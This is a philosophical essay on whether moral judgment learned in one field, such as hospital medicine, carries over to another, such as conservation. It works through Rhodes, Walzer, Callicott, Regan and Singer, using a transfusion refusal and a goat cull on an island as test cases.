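Philosophers have argued more directly about whether medicine has its own norms than they have about any other field. Beauchamp and Childress base their four principles on common morality, the norms that all morally serious people supposedly share and that underlie every special field of ethics. Bernard Gert, Charles Culver and Danner Clouser instead derive medical ethics from ten everyday rules, such as "Keep your promise" and "Do your duty". The bioethicist Rhodes (2019), in *Why not common morality?*, rejects both accounts. She first thought of medical ethics as ordinary ethical theory applied to medicine, but changed her mind as she collected examples from clinical practice that didn't fit.

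Her seven examples fall into three patterns. In two of them, something merely admirable in ordinary life becomes a duty. Anyone may sit in a corner with a coffee and a newspaper, but a nurse in a crowded emergency room has to respond to the patients. In three others, something permissible becomes forbidden. People may gossip, pick their friends by character and sleep with any adult who agrees, but a doctor has to keep patients' secrets, treat them without judging their worth, and refuse sex even with a willing patient. In the remaining two, something normally wrong becomes a duty. Doctors have to ask strangers about their bowels, which would normally be rude, and question whether other adults are fit to make their own decisions, which would normally be disrespectful.

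Rhodes explains these differences by what society lets doctors do. They may ask strangers to undress, cut them open, give them drugs that can be poisonous, and sometimes treat or confine them against their will. Because these powers are dangerous, doctors need rules of their own, and patients have to be able to trust doctors. The first of her sixteen duties of medical ethics is therefore to seek trust and deserve it. Others include basing decisions on scientific evidence, assessing whether patients are able to make their own decisions, and policing the profession. She contrasts medicine with roles such as parent or baker, which any adult may take on and whose special obligations come from an explicit or implicit promise.

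The debate depends largely on the logical question of whether the same standards can support opposite judgments about one sort of conduct. Rhodes, in *A Defence of medical ethics as uncommon morality*, replies to her critics that they can't, and she doubts that a promise could turn a responsibility into its opposite. But the same everyday norms about property and promises can forbid an act in one case and require it in another because the facts are different. They forbid your neighbour to let himself into your house while you are away, but require him to if you have given him a key and he has promised to feed the cat. Rhodes herself allows that her examples might show a difference in the situations, in the principles, or in both.

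Several of her critics use this opening. Ruth Macklin argues in *Common morality and medical ethics* (2019) that common morality accounts for the differences in all seven examples. It already includes an obligation to prevent harm to others when doing so is easy, so it never allowed people merely to mind their own business. Charles Foster goes further in *Doctors should be morally common*. He thinks each example supports the opposite of Rhodes's conclusion, and that a separate ethics for doctors would be dangerous because it would cut their decisions off from the patients they serve. Childress and Beauchamp reply in *Common Morality Principles in Biomedical Ethics* (2021) that the claim that medical ethics is autonomous rests on a misunderstanding of their view, and that the proposed alternative has major deficiencies.

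Rhodes's argument is stronger for patients who never gave anyone permission to overrule them. A man with a strangulated hernia refuses surgery because he fears that aliens will invade him, and she thinks doctors may sometimes have to oppose such a refusal. Even this has an everyday counterpart, since a passer-by may grab a confused man who is walking into traffic. But she also discusses a far less clear case from Gert and his colleagues. An elderly woman with severe depression has lost a dangerous amount of weight. She understands that she may die and that electroconvulsive treatment would probably cure her, but she refuses it out of a fear that she herself calls irrational. Gert and his colleagues conclude that she is not capable of making the decision and that doctors should treat her over her objection. Rhodes agrees with the verdict but denies that one can derive the duty to assess her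 capacity from their rules, which forbid depriving people of freedom. Whoever is right about that, the common sense that guides the passer-by would be little help in deciding what to do for this patient.

For step 2, how much the two sides agree on matters more than which side is right. Rhodes says that Gert and his colleagues accept that a profession's duties are much more precise than the general moral rules, because the duties fit the profession's special circumstances. Annoni (2026) agrees with Gert and his colleagues that Beauchamp and Childress lack a unified theoretical foundation, but argues that nobody can derive a theory of biomedical ethics from an account of common morality alone. So even defenders of common morality seem to expect medical ethics to contain a good deal that a decent person doesn't bring to the job. They can call this specification, while Rhodes calls it a separate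 morality, but the disagreement affects only how much of a head start a decent person has.

Two gaps remain between Rhodes's argument and the thesis about competence. First, she compares medicine with everyday life rather than with business or conservation. Citing John Rawls, she suggests that every profession may have its own moral rules, but she leaves the question open. Second, others may also know about a duty that binds only doctors. The tax lawyer on the ethics committee knows that a surgeon may not sleep with her patients. A special duty requires special competence only when it is hard to work out or apply from outside the profession, as in the case of the depressed woman.

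### Walzer's spheres

In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), the political philosopher Michael Walzer extends the idea of local norms beyond the professions. He argues that different goods call for different principles of distribution, depending on what each good means in a given society. Medical care should go to people who need it, public office to people who are qualified, and ordinary commodities to people who will pay for them. In his view, injustice arises when people use success in one sphere to get goods that belong to another, for example when a rich man pays to move up the waiting list for a kidney.

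If Walzer is right, experience in one sphere can mislead people in another. A nurse who learned about fairness from triage might think it unjust that a house goes to the highest bidder rather than to the family that needs it most. Likewise, an estate agent used to selling houses that way might see nothing wrong with auctioning a kidney.

Ronald Dworkin objected that people often disagree about what a good means. Americans, for instance, have argued for decades about whether medical care is something to buy and sell, so there may be no shared meaning to consult. More important here, the instruction to distribute each good according to its meaning is itself general. Someone who had learned it on a hospital ward could ask what houses are for before deciding how to distribute them. She would then be learning a new specification of a norm she already had. Since Walzer thinks meanings vary between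 societies, she might have to learn as much if she took the same job abroad as if she changed jobs at home.

### A survey of medical and business values

Beauchamp and Childress suggest that researchers could investigate whether their principles belong to common morality. Christen, Ineichen and Tanner (2014), in *How “moral” are the principles of biomedical ethics?*, attempted this in Switzerland and also compared domains. They first used the literature, expert interviews and a small survey to list fourteen values that matter in medicine and fourteen that matter in business and finance. Eight values, including respect, loyalty and non-maleficence, appeared on both lists.

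Students and staff of the University of Zurich and members of a network of health professionals then rated the medical values, while economics students and staff rated the business ones. After excluding people who seemed to have answered carelessly, the researchers had 317 participants for medicine and 247 for business (one of their tables gives 274). Fewer than a third of each group had worked in the field. Participants read three examples of each value and rated it from 1 to 6 on several scales. One scale measured how moral the value was. A moral value was defined as one that is held to apply universally and that makes the corresponding acts right or wrong. Two other scales measured how far the value concerned the community rather than the self, and cooperation rather than competition.

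Respect, loyalty and responsibility were among the most clearly moral values in both domains, and reputation and performance were among the least moral. But in medicine, none of the values that represent the four principles was in the most moral group, and autonomy was close to the least moral group. In business, non-maleficence and fairness were both in the most moral group.

Of the 24 comparisons (eight shared values on three scales), 9 showed a statistically significant difference between the domains, whereas chance alone would produce about one. The clearest case was non-maleficence, which the medical group rated as less moral (by 0.52 points), less community-oriented (0.84) and less cooperative (0.37). Christen and colleagues suggest that people in medicine learn that harming a patient is sometimes justified, as when surgeons injure patients in order to help them. They also suggest that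 teachers usually present the four principles in cases where the principles conflict. They conclude that their results conflict with Beauchamp and Childress's claim.

That conclusion is too strong. Each group rated only its own domain, so the difference may lie between medical students and economics students rather than between medicine and business. Having both groups rate both lists would have helped separate these possibilities. The examples also differed between the surveys. One example of non-maleficence in medicine was refraining from risky interventions with doubtful prospects, which sounds as much like clinical prudence as like morality. Autonomy was at a particular disadvantage because the researchers defined a value as self-oriented if it refers to the individual, as autonomy does. But autonomy also scored low on the moral scale, so this definition can't be the whole explanation.

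In an earlier study, *Empirical investigation of the ethical reasoning of physicians and molecular biologists*, Ebbesen and Pedersen conclude that the four principles, which critics had called American, are transferable to biomedical practice in Denmark. But they examined transfer between countries, and only within biomedicine.

Even a perfect version of the Swiss survey would not show how well its participants make moral judgments. A medical student could call non-maleficence less universal than respect and still know when not to operate. Christen and colleagues cite a study in which psychology students valued the four principles but did not seem to use them directly when making decisions. The survey therefore supports step 2 only slightly, by suggesting that people may see the same value as more of a moral matter in one domain than in another.

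### If there is only one principle

Utilitarians can accept every example so far and still reject step 2. They hold that an act is right if it produces at least as much well-being as any alternative. On this view, a bluff at poker is fine because the players enjoy a game that depends on bluffing, and the lie about the scan is wrong because the patient loses his chance of treatment and other patients stop believing their nurses. The multiplier in the numerical example just summarizes how much harm a deception usually does, and Walzer's spheres and Rhodes's sixteen duties become useful rules for promoting well-being in particular circumstances. For utilitarians, the same moral principle applies in every domain, so a competent judge who moves to a new one only needs to learn the facts that differ there.

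Replying that utilitarianism is false would make step 2 depend on settling one of the oldest disputes in ethics. A better reply starts from what a utilitarian nurse would need to know on the island. Her principle makes every fact about anyone's well-being relevant, but she can't collect them all, so she has to know which ones to look for. She would need to ask whether the females have unweaned kids at that time of year, how many shots will only wound, and how many goats would starve anyway in a dry summer.

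R. M. Hare, a utilitarian, thought people should mostly rely on simple principles and trained intuitions, because they rarely have the time or information to calculate consequences and easily deceive themselves when they try. He wanted them to choose principles suited to the situations they are likely to meet. Principles that suit a hospital may not suit a conservation agency, so even a society of utilitarians would have reason to train their staff differently.

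A utilitarian can answer that the nurse only needs more factual knowledge. Once she learns that unweaned kids starve without their mothers, she can infer from her principle that this matters. This is a fair point, and it means the domains differ less than Rhodes or Walzer claim. But the tax lawyer had the decisive fact in his file and still overlooked it, and people may well learn to notice such facts one domain at a time.

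If an ecologist who knows what matters writes the briefing, the nurse may judge the cull very well after reading two pages. But to find out whether she is competent on the island, one would have to let her decide what to ask, because anyone who mentions the unweaned kids in the briefing has already noticed for her that they matter.

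## Biomedical and environmental ethics compared

The word "bioethics" originally covered both medical and environmental ethics. Van Rensselaer Potter, a cancer researcher at the University of Wisconsin, proposed it in *Bioethics, the Science of Survival* (1970) for a discipline that would combine biological knowledge with human values. He wanted a land ethic, a wildlife ethic, a population ethic and a geriatric ethic, among others, and he thought any system of values should be judged by whether the whole ecosystem survived.

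Medical ethicists soon took over the word "bioethics". By the time Potter and Potter (1995) wrote in *Global Bioethics*, most people understood it to mean the ethics of medical practice. Medical ethicists had urgent work to do. In 1972 the press revealed that US health officials had left about 400 black men in Alabama untreated for syphilis for decades to study the disease. Tom Beauchamp helped draft the federal report that followed, which made informed consent a basic requirement of research on people. At about the same time, he and James Childress were writing the book that introduced the four principles.

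Environmental ethics developed separately, partly in forestry. Aldo Leopold worked for the US Forest Service before he became a professor of wildlife management. According to Schönfeld (1998), in *How Much Is Enough?*, officials then treated national forests almost entirely as stocks of timber, and Leopold's objections went beyond what forestry could express because he thought some uses of land were wrong as well as wasteful. In *A Sand County Almanac* (1949), he called an act right when it tends to preserve the "integrity, stability, and beauty of the biotic community", and wrong when it tends otherwise. The community includes soils, waters, plants and animals. This is a form of ecological holism, the view that species, ecosystems or the land have moral standing, and is unrelated to Dancy's holism about reasons.

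Few philosophers took an interest in environmental ethics until the 1970s. In 1973 Richard Routley asked readers to imagine that the last man alive after a catastrophe destroys every animal and plant he can reach. He does it painlessly, and no human will ever miss them. If only human interests count, he does nothing wrong, yet most people feel that he does. Lamb's *The Last Man* examines what the example shows. It doesn't prove that plants have moral standing, since one could blame the man's contempt for living things instead. But it made moral standing a central question, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Environmental Ethics* describes the new field as beginning with a challenge to the assumption that humans are morally superior to everything else on earth.

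### How the fields differ

The table describes typical problems in each field.

| | Biomedical ethics | Environmental ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Whose good counts for its own sake? | The patient's, almost always without dispute | People disagree: humans only, animals that can suffer, every living thing, or species and ecosystems too |
| What can consent settle? | Usually whether treatment goes ahead | Much less, since animals, plants and future people can't give it |
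| Individuals or wholes? | Mostly one patient at a time | Mostly populations, species and ecosystems |
| How far ahead must one look? | From minutes to a lifetime | From years to many centuries |
| What is uncertain? | How this patient will respond, given results from many similar patients | How this ecosystem will respond, often with nothing similar to compare, and what would count as health |
| Who decides? | The patient or a representative, with clinicians | Governments, agencies and landowners |
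| How do people usually argue? | From a few shared principles and from past cases | From rival theories of value, together with ecology and economics |
| Which facts matter most? | Diagnosis, outlook, the patient's state of mind | Population biology, land use, the history of the place |

Uncertainty is the least obvious of these differences. A doctor can compare a patient's temperature with 98.6 degrees Fahrenheit. J. Baird Callicott, the philosopher who has done the most to develop Leopold's ethic, conceded in *Reply* (1990) that ecology had no comparable norms for ecosystem health. He also agreed with a critic that the usual substitute, the state of the land before Europeans arrived, makes little sense because ecosystems change anyway. The nurse would therefore have to ask both what will happen to the island once the goats are gone and which possible outcome would count as healthy. Doctors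 also disagree about what would be a good outcome for a dying man, but they can ask him what he wants.

Callicott compared the ecology of his day to nineteenth-century medicine and hoped that it would develop norms of its own. If it does, this difference between the fields will shrink. The difference in time horizon looks more permanent. The Potters wanted bioethicists to think ahead to the year 3000, while people drawing up a care plan do not have to look that far ahead.

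It is also harder in environmental ethics to find out who may speak for those affected. In a hospital, a nurse can usually identify a patient's legal representative within hours. But in 1985 a US appeals court dismissed an animal welfare group's suit to stop the Navy from shooting goats that were eating endangered plants on San Clemente Island, off California. The court held that the group had suffered no injury of its own.

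Medicine has its own disputes about the moral standing of embryos, fetuses and laboratory animals, so a nurse from a fertility clinic would have met the question before. Medicine also deals with whole populations, in vaccination and the allocation of scarce organs. People in environmental ethics, meanwhile, have very little in common. Callicott's *Animal Liberation* (1980) describes a three-way dispute. Ethical humanists give moral standing only to human beings, on the grounds that only humans are rational, for instance, or use language. Animal liberationists give it to every creature that can suffer. Leopold gave it to the land, but he hunted all his life and apparently never thought that hens on factory farms raised a pressing moral issue. On the island, the humanist would ask what people want from the place, the liberationist would oppose shooting the goats, and Leopold would probably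 have helped shoot them.

### The transfusion

Suppose a man of forty is bleeding from a stomach ulcer. A transfusion would almost certainly save him, but he is a Jehovah's Witness and refuses it. The four principles apply as follows.

- Respect for autonomy tells staff to let people act on their own values, and to help them do so by explaining the options and protecting them from pressure. It counts against transfusing him.
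- Beneficence, the duty to promote a person's good, counts in favour, at least if one measures his good by how long he lives.
- Non-maleficence, the duty not to cause harm, is divided. Staff who stand by as he bleeds don't inflict an injury on him, whereas staff who hold him down and give him blood do, and he may believe that they have cut him off from God.
- Justice, the fair distribution of benefits and burdens, matters little here unless blood or beds are short.

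Beauchamp and Childress don't rank the principles, so somebody has to weigh them. Most people in the field conclude that staff should respect the patient's refusal if he understands it and it is his own. Courts have often agreed. In 1990 an appeals court in Ontario upheld an award of 20,000 Canadian dollars against a doctor who had given blood to an unconscious woman, even though she had refused it on a card she carried in her purse.

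The principles also help the nurse ask the right questions, such as whether the patient has discussed his refusal with a doctor in private and whether he would accept a machine that collects his own blood and returns it. If he were eight years old, the refusal would no longer express his own settled values, and beneficence would prevail. If he were confused from loss of blood and had never mentioned the subject before, the staff would have good reason to treat him. In each case, a nurse applying the principles would look for the fact that changes the verdict.

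### Four thousand goats

The nurse then applies the same principles to the island. Respect for autonomy doesn't obviously apply, because neither goats nor plants have values to act on. She could apply it to the islanders, but their agreement would settle only whether the agency is treating them properly, not whether the goats should die.

Non-maleficence forbids the cull if it covers goats, but doesn't apply if it covers only people. Beauchamp and Childress don't confine moral concern to human beings. They added a chapter on moral status to their book in 2009, and Beauchamp later wrote a book with David DeGrazia on the ethics of animal research. That gives the nurse a reason to apply the principle to the goats, but since the plant can't suffer, doing so only strengthens the case against shooting them.

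The island plants matter because there are no others anywhere, and none of the four principles gives any weight to rarity. Suppose two hundred plants remain. Beneficence may give the nurse some reason to protect them, since a plant can flourish or wither and so might have a good that counts. But she would have the same reason to protect two hundred daisies in a mainland meadow, and nobody would shoot four thousand goats to save daisies.

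Justice is more useful for peripheral questions, such as how the cull would affect the family that lives by selling goat meat and would lose its income. Objecting that the cull is unfair to the goats, because introducing them was the sailors' mistake, treats it as a punishment, and goats can't deserve punishment or be wrongly accused.

An easier way to bring the plant under the four principles is to say that people would be worse off without it, because botanists want to study it, future islanders may love it, or it may contain a useful drug. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that some environmental ethicists think this sort of enlightened concern for human beings is enough. Beneficence towards people would then support the cull, but only as long as people wanted the plant more than the goats. If visitors came for the goats and had never heard of the plant, the same reasoning would favour letting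 it die out. Someone who thinks the extinction would still be a loss needs a further principle, which the nurse did not learn on the ward.

The four principles are of some use on the island. Non-maleficence gives her reason to insist on marksmen who kill cleanly, to avoid the season when females are nursing, and to ask about a fence before any shooting starts. But the principles don't help her weigh the species against the individual animals, which is what the agency wants advice on.

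### The land ethic on the ward

Leopold's maxim readily supports the cull. Callicott remarks in *The Land Ethic* that the most direct way to save an endangered plant is often to eradicate the feral animals that threaten it. If anything, the maxim supports the cull too easily, because it leaves out suffering and so gives no reason to prefer a clean shot to a slow poison that protects the vegetation equally well.

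The maxim offers almost no guidance about the man with the ulcer, because whether he lives or dies will make no noticeable difference to any ecosystem. Any very small difference probably favours his death, since he drives a car and eats beef. But it also favours the death of the woman in the next bed, who wants a transfusion and is waiting for it. The maxim therefore gives us no way to distinguish a patient who refuses blood from one whose doctors deny it to her. The two patients differ in what they have chosen, and choice is not part of the integrity, stability or beauty of a biotic community.

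A conservationist who joined the hospital's ethics committee would not reason like this, because he has parents and friends and knew that people's choices matter long before he heard of Leopold. The thought experiment concerns what the land ethic contributes, and it contributes nothing helpful on the ward. Ordinary life teaches people a good deal about refusals but very little about extinction, so one might expect the conservationist to do better on the ward than the nurse does on the island, even if professional training helps neither of them.

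### Regan's charge and Callicott's reply

Tom Regan thought that animals with beliefs, desires and some sense of their own future have rights, and that belonging to a rare species doesn't give an animal extra rights. In *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983) he pointed out that Leopold's maxim seems to permit killing a person to save a rare wildflower, if the flower does more for the biotic community. He called this "environmental fascism". In 1984 William Aiken drew the more alarming conclusion that, on his reading of the land ethic, humans would have a duty to eliminate 90 per cent of their own numbers.

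The word "fascism" is confusing because, as Hassan (2021) points out in *Inherit the Wasteland*, nothing in ecological holism favours one race or nation over another. He thinks the real objection is that holism would allow governments to override people's fundamental rights for the sake of the environment. Regan's complaint also covered animals, and the lecture notes *Leopold's Land Ethic* list shooting feral goats to protect endangered plants among the things that holism allows and critics condemn.

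Callicott answers that Leopold never meant the land ethic to replace the rest of morality. Leopold described the stages of ethics as "accretions", so each new stage adds duties without removing the old ones. Someone who becomes a citizen still has duties as a daughter and a neighbour. In the same way, a member of the biotic community still has to respect human rights.

Duties to different communities can conflict, and Callicott offers two rules for resolving this. The first gives priority to older and more intimate communities, so feeding one's children comes before giving to charity. The second gives priority to stronger interests, so a parent shouldn't buy her children luxuries while the neighbours' children go hungry. The second rule can override the first. Gary Varner had objected that a supporter of the land ethic would have to vote against protecting the spotted owl if loggers would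 lose their jobs, since people are the closer community. Callicott replies that protecting the owl takes priority because it faces extinction, whereas the loggers can find other work and receive compensation. He adds that if the choice were between killing thousands of loggers and cutting down millions of old trees, the duty to the loggers would come first.

This does settle the cases of the wildflower and the 90 per cent. Under both rules, human ethics should also decide the case of the man with the ulcer, because he belongs to the older community and his interest in what happens to his body is far stronger than any effect on an ecosystem. But a reader of Callicott who knew nothing else about medicine would learn only that the patient matters more than the forest, not whether to respect his refusal or save his life.

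The rules are also hard to apply to the goats. The first doesn't help, since neither the goats nor the plant belongs to the human community. The second requires comparing the goats' interest in staying alive with the plant species' interest in continuing to exist. But Callicott had said in his 1990 reply that he doesn't think biological communities have interests, and when he states the second rule he uses the word "interests" "for lack of a better". He likens the extinction of the owl to genocide. Anyone who agrees will find the island case easy to decide too, but that judgment of extinction has to come from outside the rules.

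Hassan also reports Y. S. Lo's 2001 criticism that Callicott saves the theory only by borrowing ideas foreign to it. Defenders of holism then seem to face a choice between giving up what was distinctive about their view and accepting that the whole can override important human interests. Callicott would reject this choice because he thinks his two rules follow from the idea of community underlying the land ethic. *Callicottian Land Ethic's Morally Conservative and Totalitarian Implications* argues that the theory still goes wrong in dealings between people, for example by exaggerating the harm of social reforms. If so, the problem extends beyond killing surplus people, and applying a way of thinking designed for marshes and forests to a society may make people too suspicious of change.

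This dispute supports step 2 mainly because Regan and Callicott would presumably agree about the transfusion. Both respect human rights, and neither has any reason to force blood on a competent adult. Yet Regan's theory forbids the cull and Callicott's supports it, so at least one of them is wrong about the goats. Both could still get full marks on a test made up entirely of hospital cases.

Callicott comes close to stating step 2. He writes that the biotic community is so unlike any human one that we can't assume that what is wrong between people is also wrong between its members, where every creature lives by the death of others. Varner (1991), in *No Holism without Pluralism*, doubts that ecosystems have moral standing, but says that if they do, it must be for a very different reason from the one that applies to individual people. They disagree about whether one theory can cover both people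 and ecosystems. Callicott objects elsewhere to using Kant for people, animal rights for animals and Leopold for land, because a person who did so would hold inconsistent ideas of what is right. Varner thinks Leopold's view already requires that kind of split. Step 2 doesn't depend on who is right, because even on Callicott's single theory each community brings its own duties, and a person can know one set without the other.

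### Cases that belong to both fields

Many problems belong to both biomedical and environmental ethics, so the two fields are not completely separate. The Hastings Center's *Environment, Ethics, and Human Health* gives the example of mosquito control, which protects people from disease but can damage the environment in ways that harm health.

A gene drive is a genetic change that passes to nearly all of an animal's offspring instead of half, so it can spread through a wild population even if it harms the animals that carry it. In 2018, researchers in London used one to wipe out caged populations of a mosquito species that transmits malaria within eleven generations. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, most of them young children in Africa.

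The nurse and the conservationist each know something the other needs in deciding whether to release a gene drive in mosquitoes. The nurse's first instinct might be to ask everyone affected for consent. But mosquitoes fly between villages and across borders, so if one refusal could stop the project, as it can stop a transfusion, nobody could ever release a gene drive. She would have to ask instead who may decide for a region, and what the people who disagree are owed. Target Malaria, a consortium that hopes to use gene drives in Africa, sought villagers' agreement before it released modified mosquitoes without a gene drive in Burkina Faso, but the national government halted its work there in August 2025. The conservationist may think every extinction is a grave wrong, but he has to weigh the loss of a mosquito species against the lives of hundreds of thousands of children, and his work with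 island plants will hardly have prepared him for that.

Antibiotic resistance has much the same structure as pollution, although it looks purely medical and doesn't raise the question of moral standing, because nobody thinks bacteria have any. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a course of antibiotics would shorten a child's earache by a day but carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading, through resistant bacteria, to a stranger's death years later. A doctor who considers only the child will prescribe it. If a million doctors do the same, about a hundred people will die. They can't consent, and no one will find out who they were. An environmental regulator would recognise the problem at once, as would a nurse who had worked in infection control.

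Hospitals also pollute directly. Desflurane, an anaesthetic gas, warms the atmosphere roughly 2,500 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide over a century, and for most patients other anaesthetics work just as well. A decent anaesthetist needs only to learn this to see that she should usually use one of the others. Kidney dialysis is a harder case because it uses a lot of water and electricity, but its patients would die without it. The four principles help again here, since non-maleficence and justice cover the people whom climate change harms. But clinicians rarely learn on the ward how to weigh a tiny contribution to a distant harm against a large benefit to the patient they are treating.

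These cases suggest that "environmental" covers several demands that usually, but not always, occur together. Resistance causes delayed, scattered harm to victims whose moral standing is undisputed. The gene drive adds the possible loss of a species. An embryologist is used to disputes about moral standing but not to thinking about populations. If transfer depends on shared elements, as Thorndike and Woodworth thought, then what two problems have in common should predict it better than the name of the field, which is only a rough guide. The nurse might do well on dialysis and badly on the goats, although courses on environmental ethics cover both.

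### Proposals to reunite the fields

Potter never accepted the split between biomedical and environmental ethics. He renamed his project in *Global Bioethics* (1988), and the Potters later described it as pursuing health care together with "earth care". In health care, they saw a central conflict between concern for the quality of life and the belief that all human life is sacred. In earth care, they saw one between the quality of the environment and what they called the sanctity of the dollar. They thought sanctity should give way to quality in both.

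The parallel is less helpful than it looks. The nurse may well agree that staff needn't prolong every life regardless of its quality, but she can't work out from that what a species is worth. Where the Potters do apply a single standard to both fields, medical ethicists will object. The Potters wanted moral limits on human fertility for the sake of survival. They asked governments to promote voluntary restraint, but they also said that the freedom to have children needs to be constrained. Somebody who learned from hospital cases that reproductive choices belong to the patient would find this hard to accept. People would have to settle this disagreement before the fields could share a set of principles.

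Lisa Lee (2017), in *A Bridge Back to the Future*, traces biomedical and environmental ethics to Leopold and Potter and says that the two fields have separated over the past five decades. She proposes connecting them through public health ethics, because it already deals with whole communities and has moved towards questions of social justice. Bioethicists would need to recognise how human health depends on animals and the environment, learn the theory and practice of public health ethics, and use its methods for solving problems. An editorial responding to her, *We Can and Must Rebuild the Bridges of Interdisciplinary Bioethics*, partly blames the separation on the dominance of Western principlism, the approach built on the four principles.

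Public health ethics would help the nurse with several rows of the table, because it would accustom her to thinking about populations, decisions that no individual can veto, and victims she will never meet. But those populations are normally human. Public health ethics can explain why a polluted river matters to the people who drink from it, but it is much less useful for explaining why a plant that nobody eats matters. Lee's bridge would therefore help her with most of the antibiotic resistance case but only part of the island case.

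Jessica Pierce and Andrew Jameton start from health care in *The Ethics of Environmentally Responsible Health Care* (2004). They argue that medicine damages the environment on which health depends, so the people who run it are responsible for that damage. Doctors can easily accept this argument because it needs no theory about the moral standing of ecosystems, but for the same reason it doesn't address the case of the goats.

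Fritz Jahr, a German pastor who used the term "bio-ethics" long before Potter, wanted to extend Kant's moral imperative to all forms of life. *Environmental Bioethics and the Problem of Interdependence* (Blog of the APA, 2026) mentions him in arguing that bioethics is moving back towards the environment. It reports that 52 of the last 466 articles in the *American Journal of Bioethics* (11 per cent) had titles emphasising One Health, the idea that human, animal and environmental health are connected. Even this figure may overstate the change, because the journal prints short commentaries alongside its main articles, and a single main article on One Health can prompt many commentaries with such titles. An author can also accept that human health depends on wetlands and still have no view on whether a wetland matters for its own sake.

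Those who want to reunite biomedical and environmental ethics are right that the fields separated partly by historical accident, and a different history might have produced nurses who knew more about environmental questions. But a common origin doesn't show that people trained in one field can judge well in the other. If they could, there would be less need for the bridge Lee proposes between the two.

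### What carries over

Much of the nurse's skill should carry over to the decision about the goats. She knows to ask what happens if nobody does anything, and whether anyone has tried a gentler method. On the committee she learned to separate disagreements about facts from disagreements about values, which is useful when one ecologist says that a fence won't work and another says that it isn't worth the money. She will want to know whether the firm that would do the shooting also wrote the report recommending it. Her concern for suffering carries over too, though she may have to learn to recognize fear in goats.

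Her experience of speaking for patients who can't speak for themselves is less clearly useful, because it could lead her to treat each goat as a patient and overlook the plant. The conservationist risks the opposite mistake when he joins the hospital's committee, because he is used to accepting the loss of some individuals for the sake of a population.

None of the writers discussed here gave the same people cases from both fields, so the comparison shows that medicine and conservation make different demands, but not how often people who meet one set of demands fail to meet the other. Perhaps most experienced nurses would notice within an hour that their usual questions leave out the plant. Hospitals also teach people to call in a specialist when a case lies outside their own field, and a nurse who does that on the island may avoid a bad decision even before she has learned to judge such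 cases herself.

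## Whether moral expertise and virtue come whole or by domain

Even if medicine and conservation make different demands, someone who learns to meet one set might be able to meet the other too. Step 3 is the claim that this does not always happen. Philosophers have discussed the question in two largely separate debates, one about whether anybody can be an expert on moral questions and the other about whether a person can have one virtue, such as courage, without the rest.

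### Singer's moral expert

In the 1930s and 1940s, leading British philosophers denied that their subject qualified them to give moral advice. Singer (2015) recalls in *From Moral Neutrality to Effective Altruism* that C. D. Broad thought ethical theory could no more teach people to act rightly than the mathematics of a ball's flight could teach them golf.

Singer had attacked this view in *Moral Experts* (1972). His example is someone deciding whether to eat meat. She has to find out how much farm animals suffer, how a vegetarian diet would affect her health, and whether giving up meat would leave more food for others. She then has to combine these facts with her moral views, while remembering that she may reason badly because she likes meat. Singer thinks that people who know moral concepts and arguments and have plenty of time, as moral philosophers do, will reach a soundly based conclusion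 more often than people without these advantages.

Nothing in the argument limits such an expert to one subject. *Epistemic Authorities and Skilled Agents* (Bina, Bonicalzi and Croce, 2024) lists three conditions that Singer and Deane Wells later set for moral expertise: an understanding of ethics and its main theories, skill in argument, and appropriate information about the matter at hand. If these conditions are right, only knowledge of ordinary facts fails to carry over from one subject to another, and a philosopher can get that by reading, as anyone else would.

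But Singer also counts choosing which information is relevant among the hard parts, and it isn't obvious that philosophers train for that. They mostly discuss cases in which somebody has already chosen the facts. In Singer's best-known case, for example, you can save a child from drowning in a shallow pond, but only by ruining your expensive shoes. A philosopher could explain exactly why you must save the child and still read the file on the man with gangrene as the tax lawyer did. Having plenty of time would help the philosopher, but time isn't expertise, and the nurse would have just as much of it if the hospital gave her six months' leave to study.

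Most philosophers side with Singer. Bina and colleagues report a survey in which more than four thousand philosophers from almost a hundred countries assessed their own profession. Almost 40 per cent thought philosophers have superior analytical skills on moral matters, and almost 50 per cent thought they also know better what is right on particular occasions.

### Doubts about the expert

Cowley (2005), in *A new rejection of moral expertise*, argues that both sides of the debate over moral expertise overlook how ethics is personal in a very specific way. Priaulx, Weinel and Wrigley (2014), in *Rethinking Moral Expertise*, describe how he applies this to euthanasia. In his view, any educated person knows the main arguments for and against it, and a philosopher who concludes that one consideration outweighs another relies on an intuition about their weight, just as her neighbour does.

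Singer's later lecture partly supports this, since he admits that people whose moral beliefs conflict can always restore consistency by giving up the belief he hoped they would keep.

Still, Cowley's example favours him, because newspapers have covered the arguments about euthanasia for decades. Few people could list the arguments about whether a species matters apart from its members. Somebody who has studied those arguments can help the conservation agency by listing them before anyone starts weighing them, even if her intuitions about how much each should count are no better than the islanders'. That sort of expertise would cover only the topics she had studied.

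Ana Iltis and Mark Sheehan raised a different doubt in 2016. They argued that an ethics expert would need expertise in knowing what ought to be done, and they doubted that hospital ethics consultants have it, although they may be experts in other things. A consultant might, for example, be very good at calming a quarrel between a family and a surgeon, or know consent law thoroughly. The nurse's reputation could rest largely on such skills. If so, some of what her colleagues admire would be useful on the island, where people are also quarrelling, but it wouldn't show that she judges well in either place.

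### Expertise that belongs to a group

In *Moral Expertise in Clinical Ethics*, two hospital ethicists, Watson and Guidry-Grimes, reply that some people are experts at helping others make better moral decisions in medicine. In their department, one ethicist is a Kantian, one is a pragmatist, one is a particularist (someone who puts the details of a case before general principles), and a fourth refuses to commit to any approach. Yet in the vast majority of consultations, all four agree on what matters in the case and what to recommend.

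This is good evidence that hospital ethicists don't need to share a theory. But they share some starting points, such as that patients of sound mind may refuse any treatment and that a surrogate should speak for the patient. Nobody has agreed on such starting points for the goats, so the four might disagree about the island as sharply as Regan and Callicott do.

Watson and Guidry-Grimes concede that hospital ethicists rarely find out whether their advice was good. They borrow the psychologist Robin Hogarth's distinction between kind learning environments, such as surgery, where people soon see whether they have succeeded, and wicked ones, where feedback is missing or misleading. If the nurse advises against an amputation and the patient dies at home a month later, she can't tell from his death whether she was wrong. She may therefore have been corrected very little in fifteen years of experience,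 so her competence even on the ward is less certain than her colleagues assume.

Priaulx and colleagues think philosophers have argued badly about moral expertise because they assume that an expert must belong to an elite and have authority over everyone else. They turn instead to the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans, who define expertise by tacit knowledge, which people can't fully put into words and pick up by spending time with a group that has it. Nearly everyone in Britain becomes an expert in English this way, but few become experts in astrophysics. On this account, most people have an everyday moral expertise. Members of ethics committees gain a further, specialist kind by taking part in the committees' work, and philosophers can contribute a third kind, such as skill in checking whether an argument is consistent.

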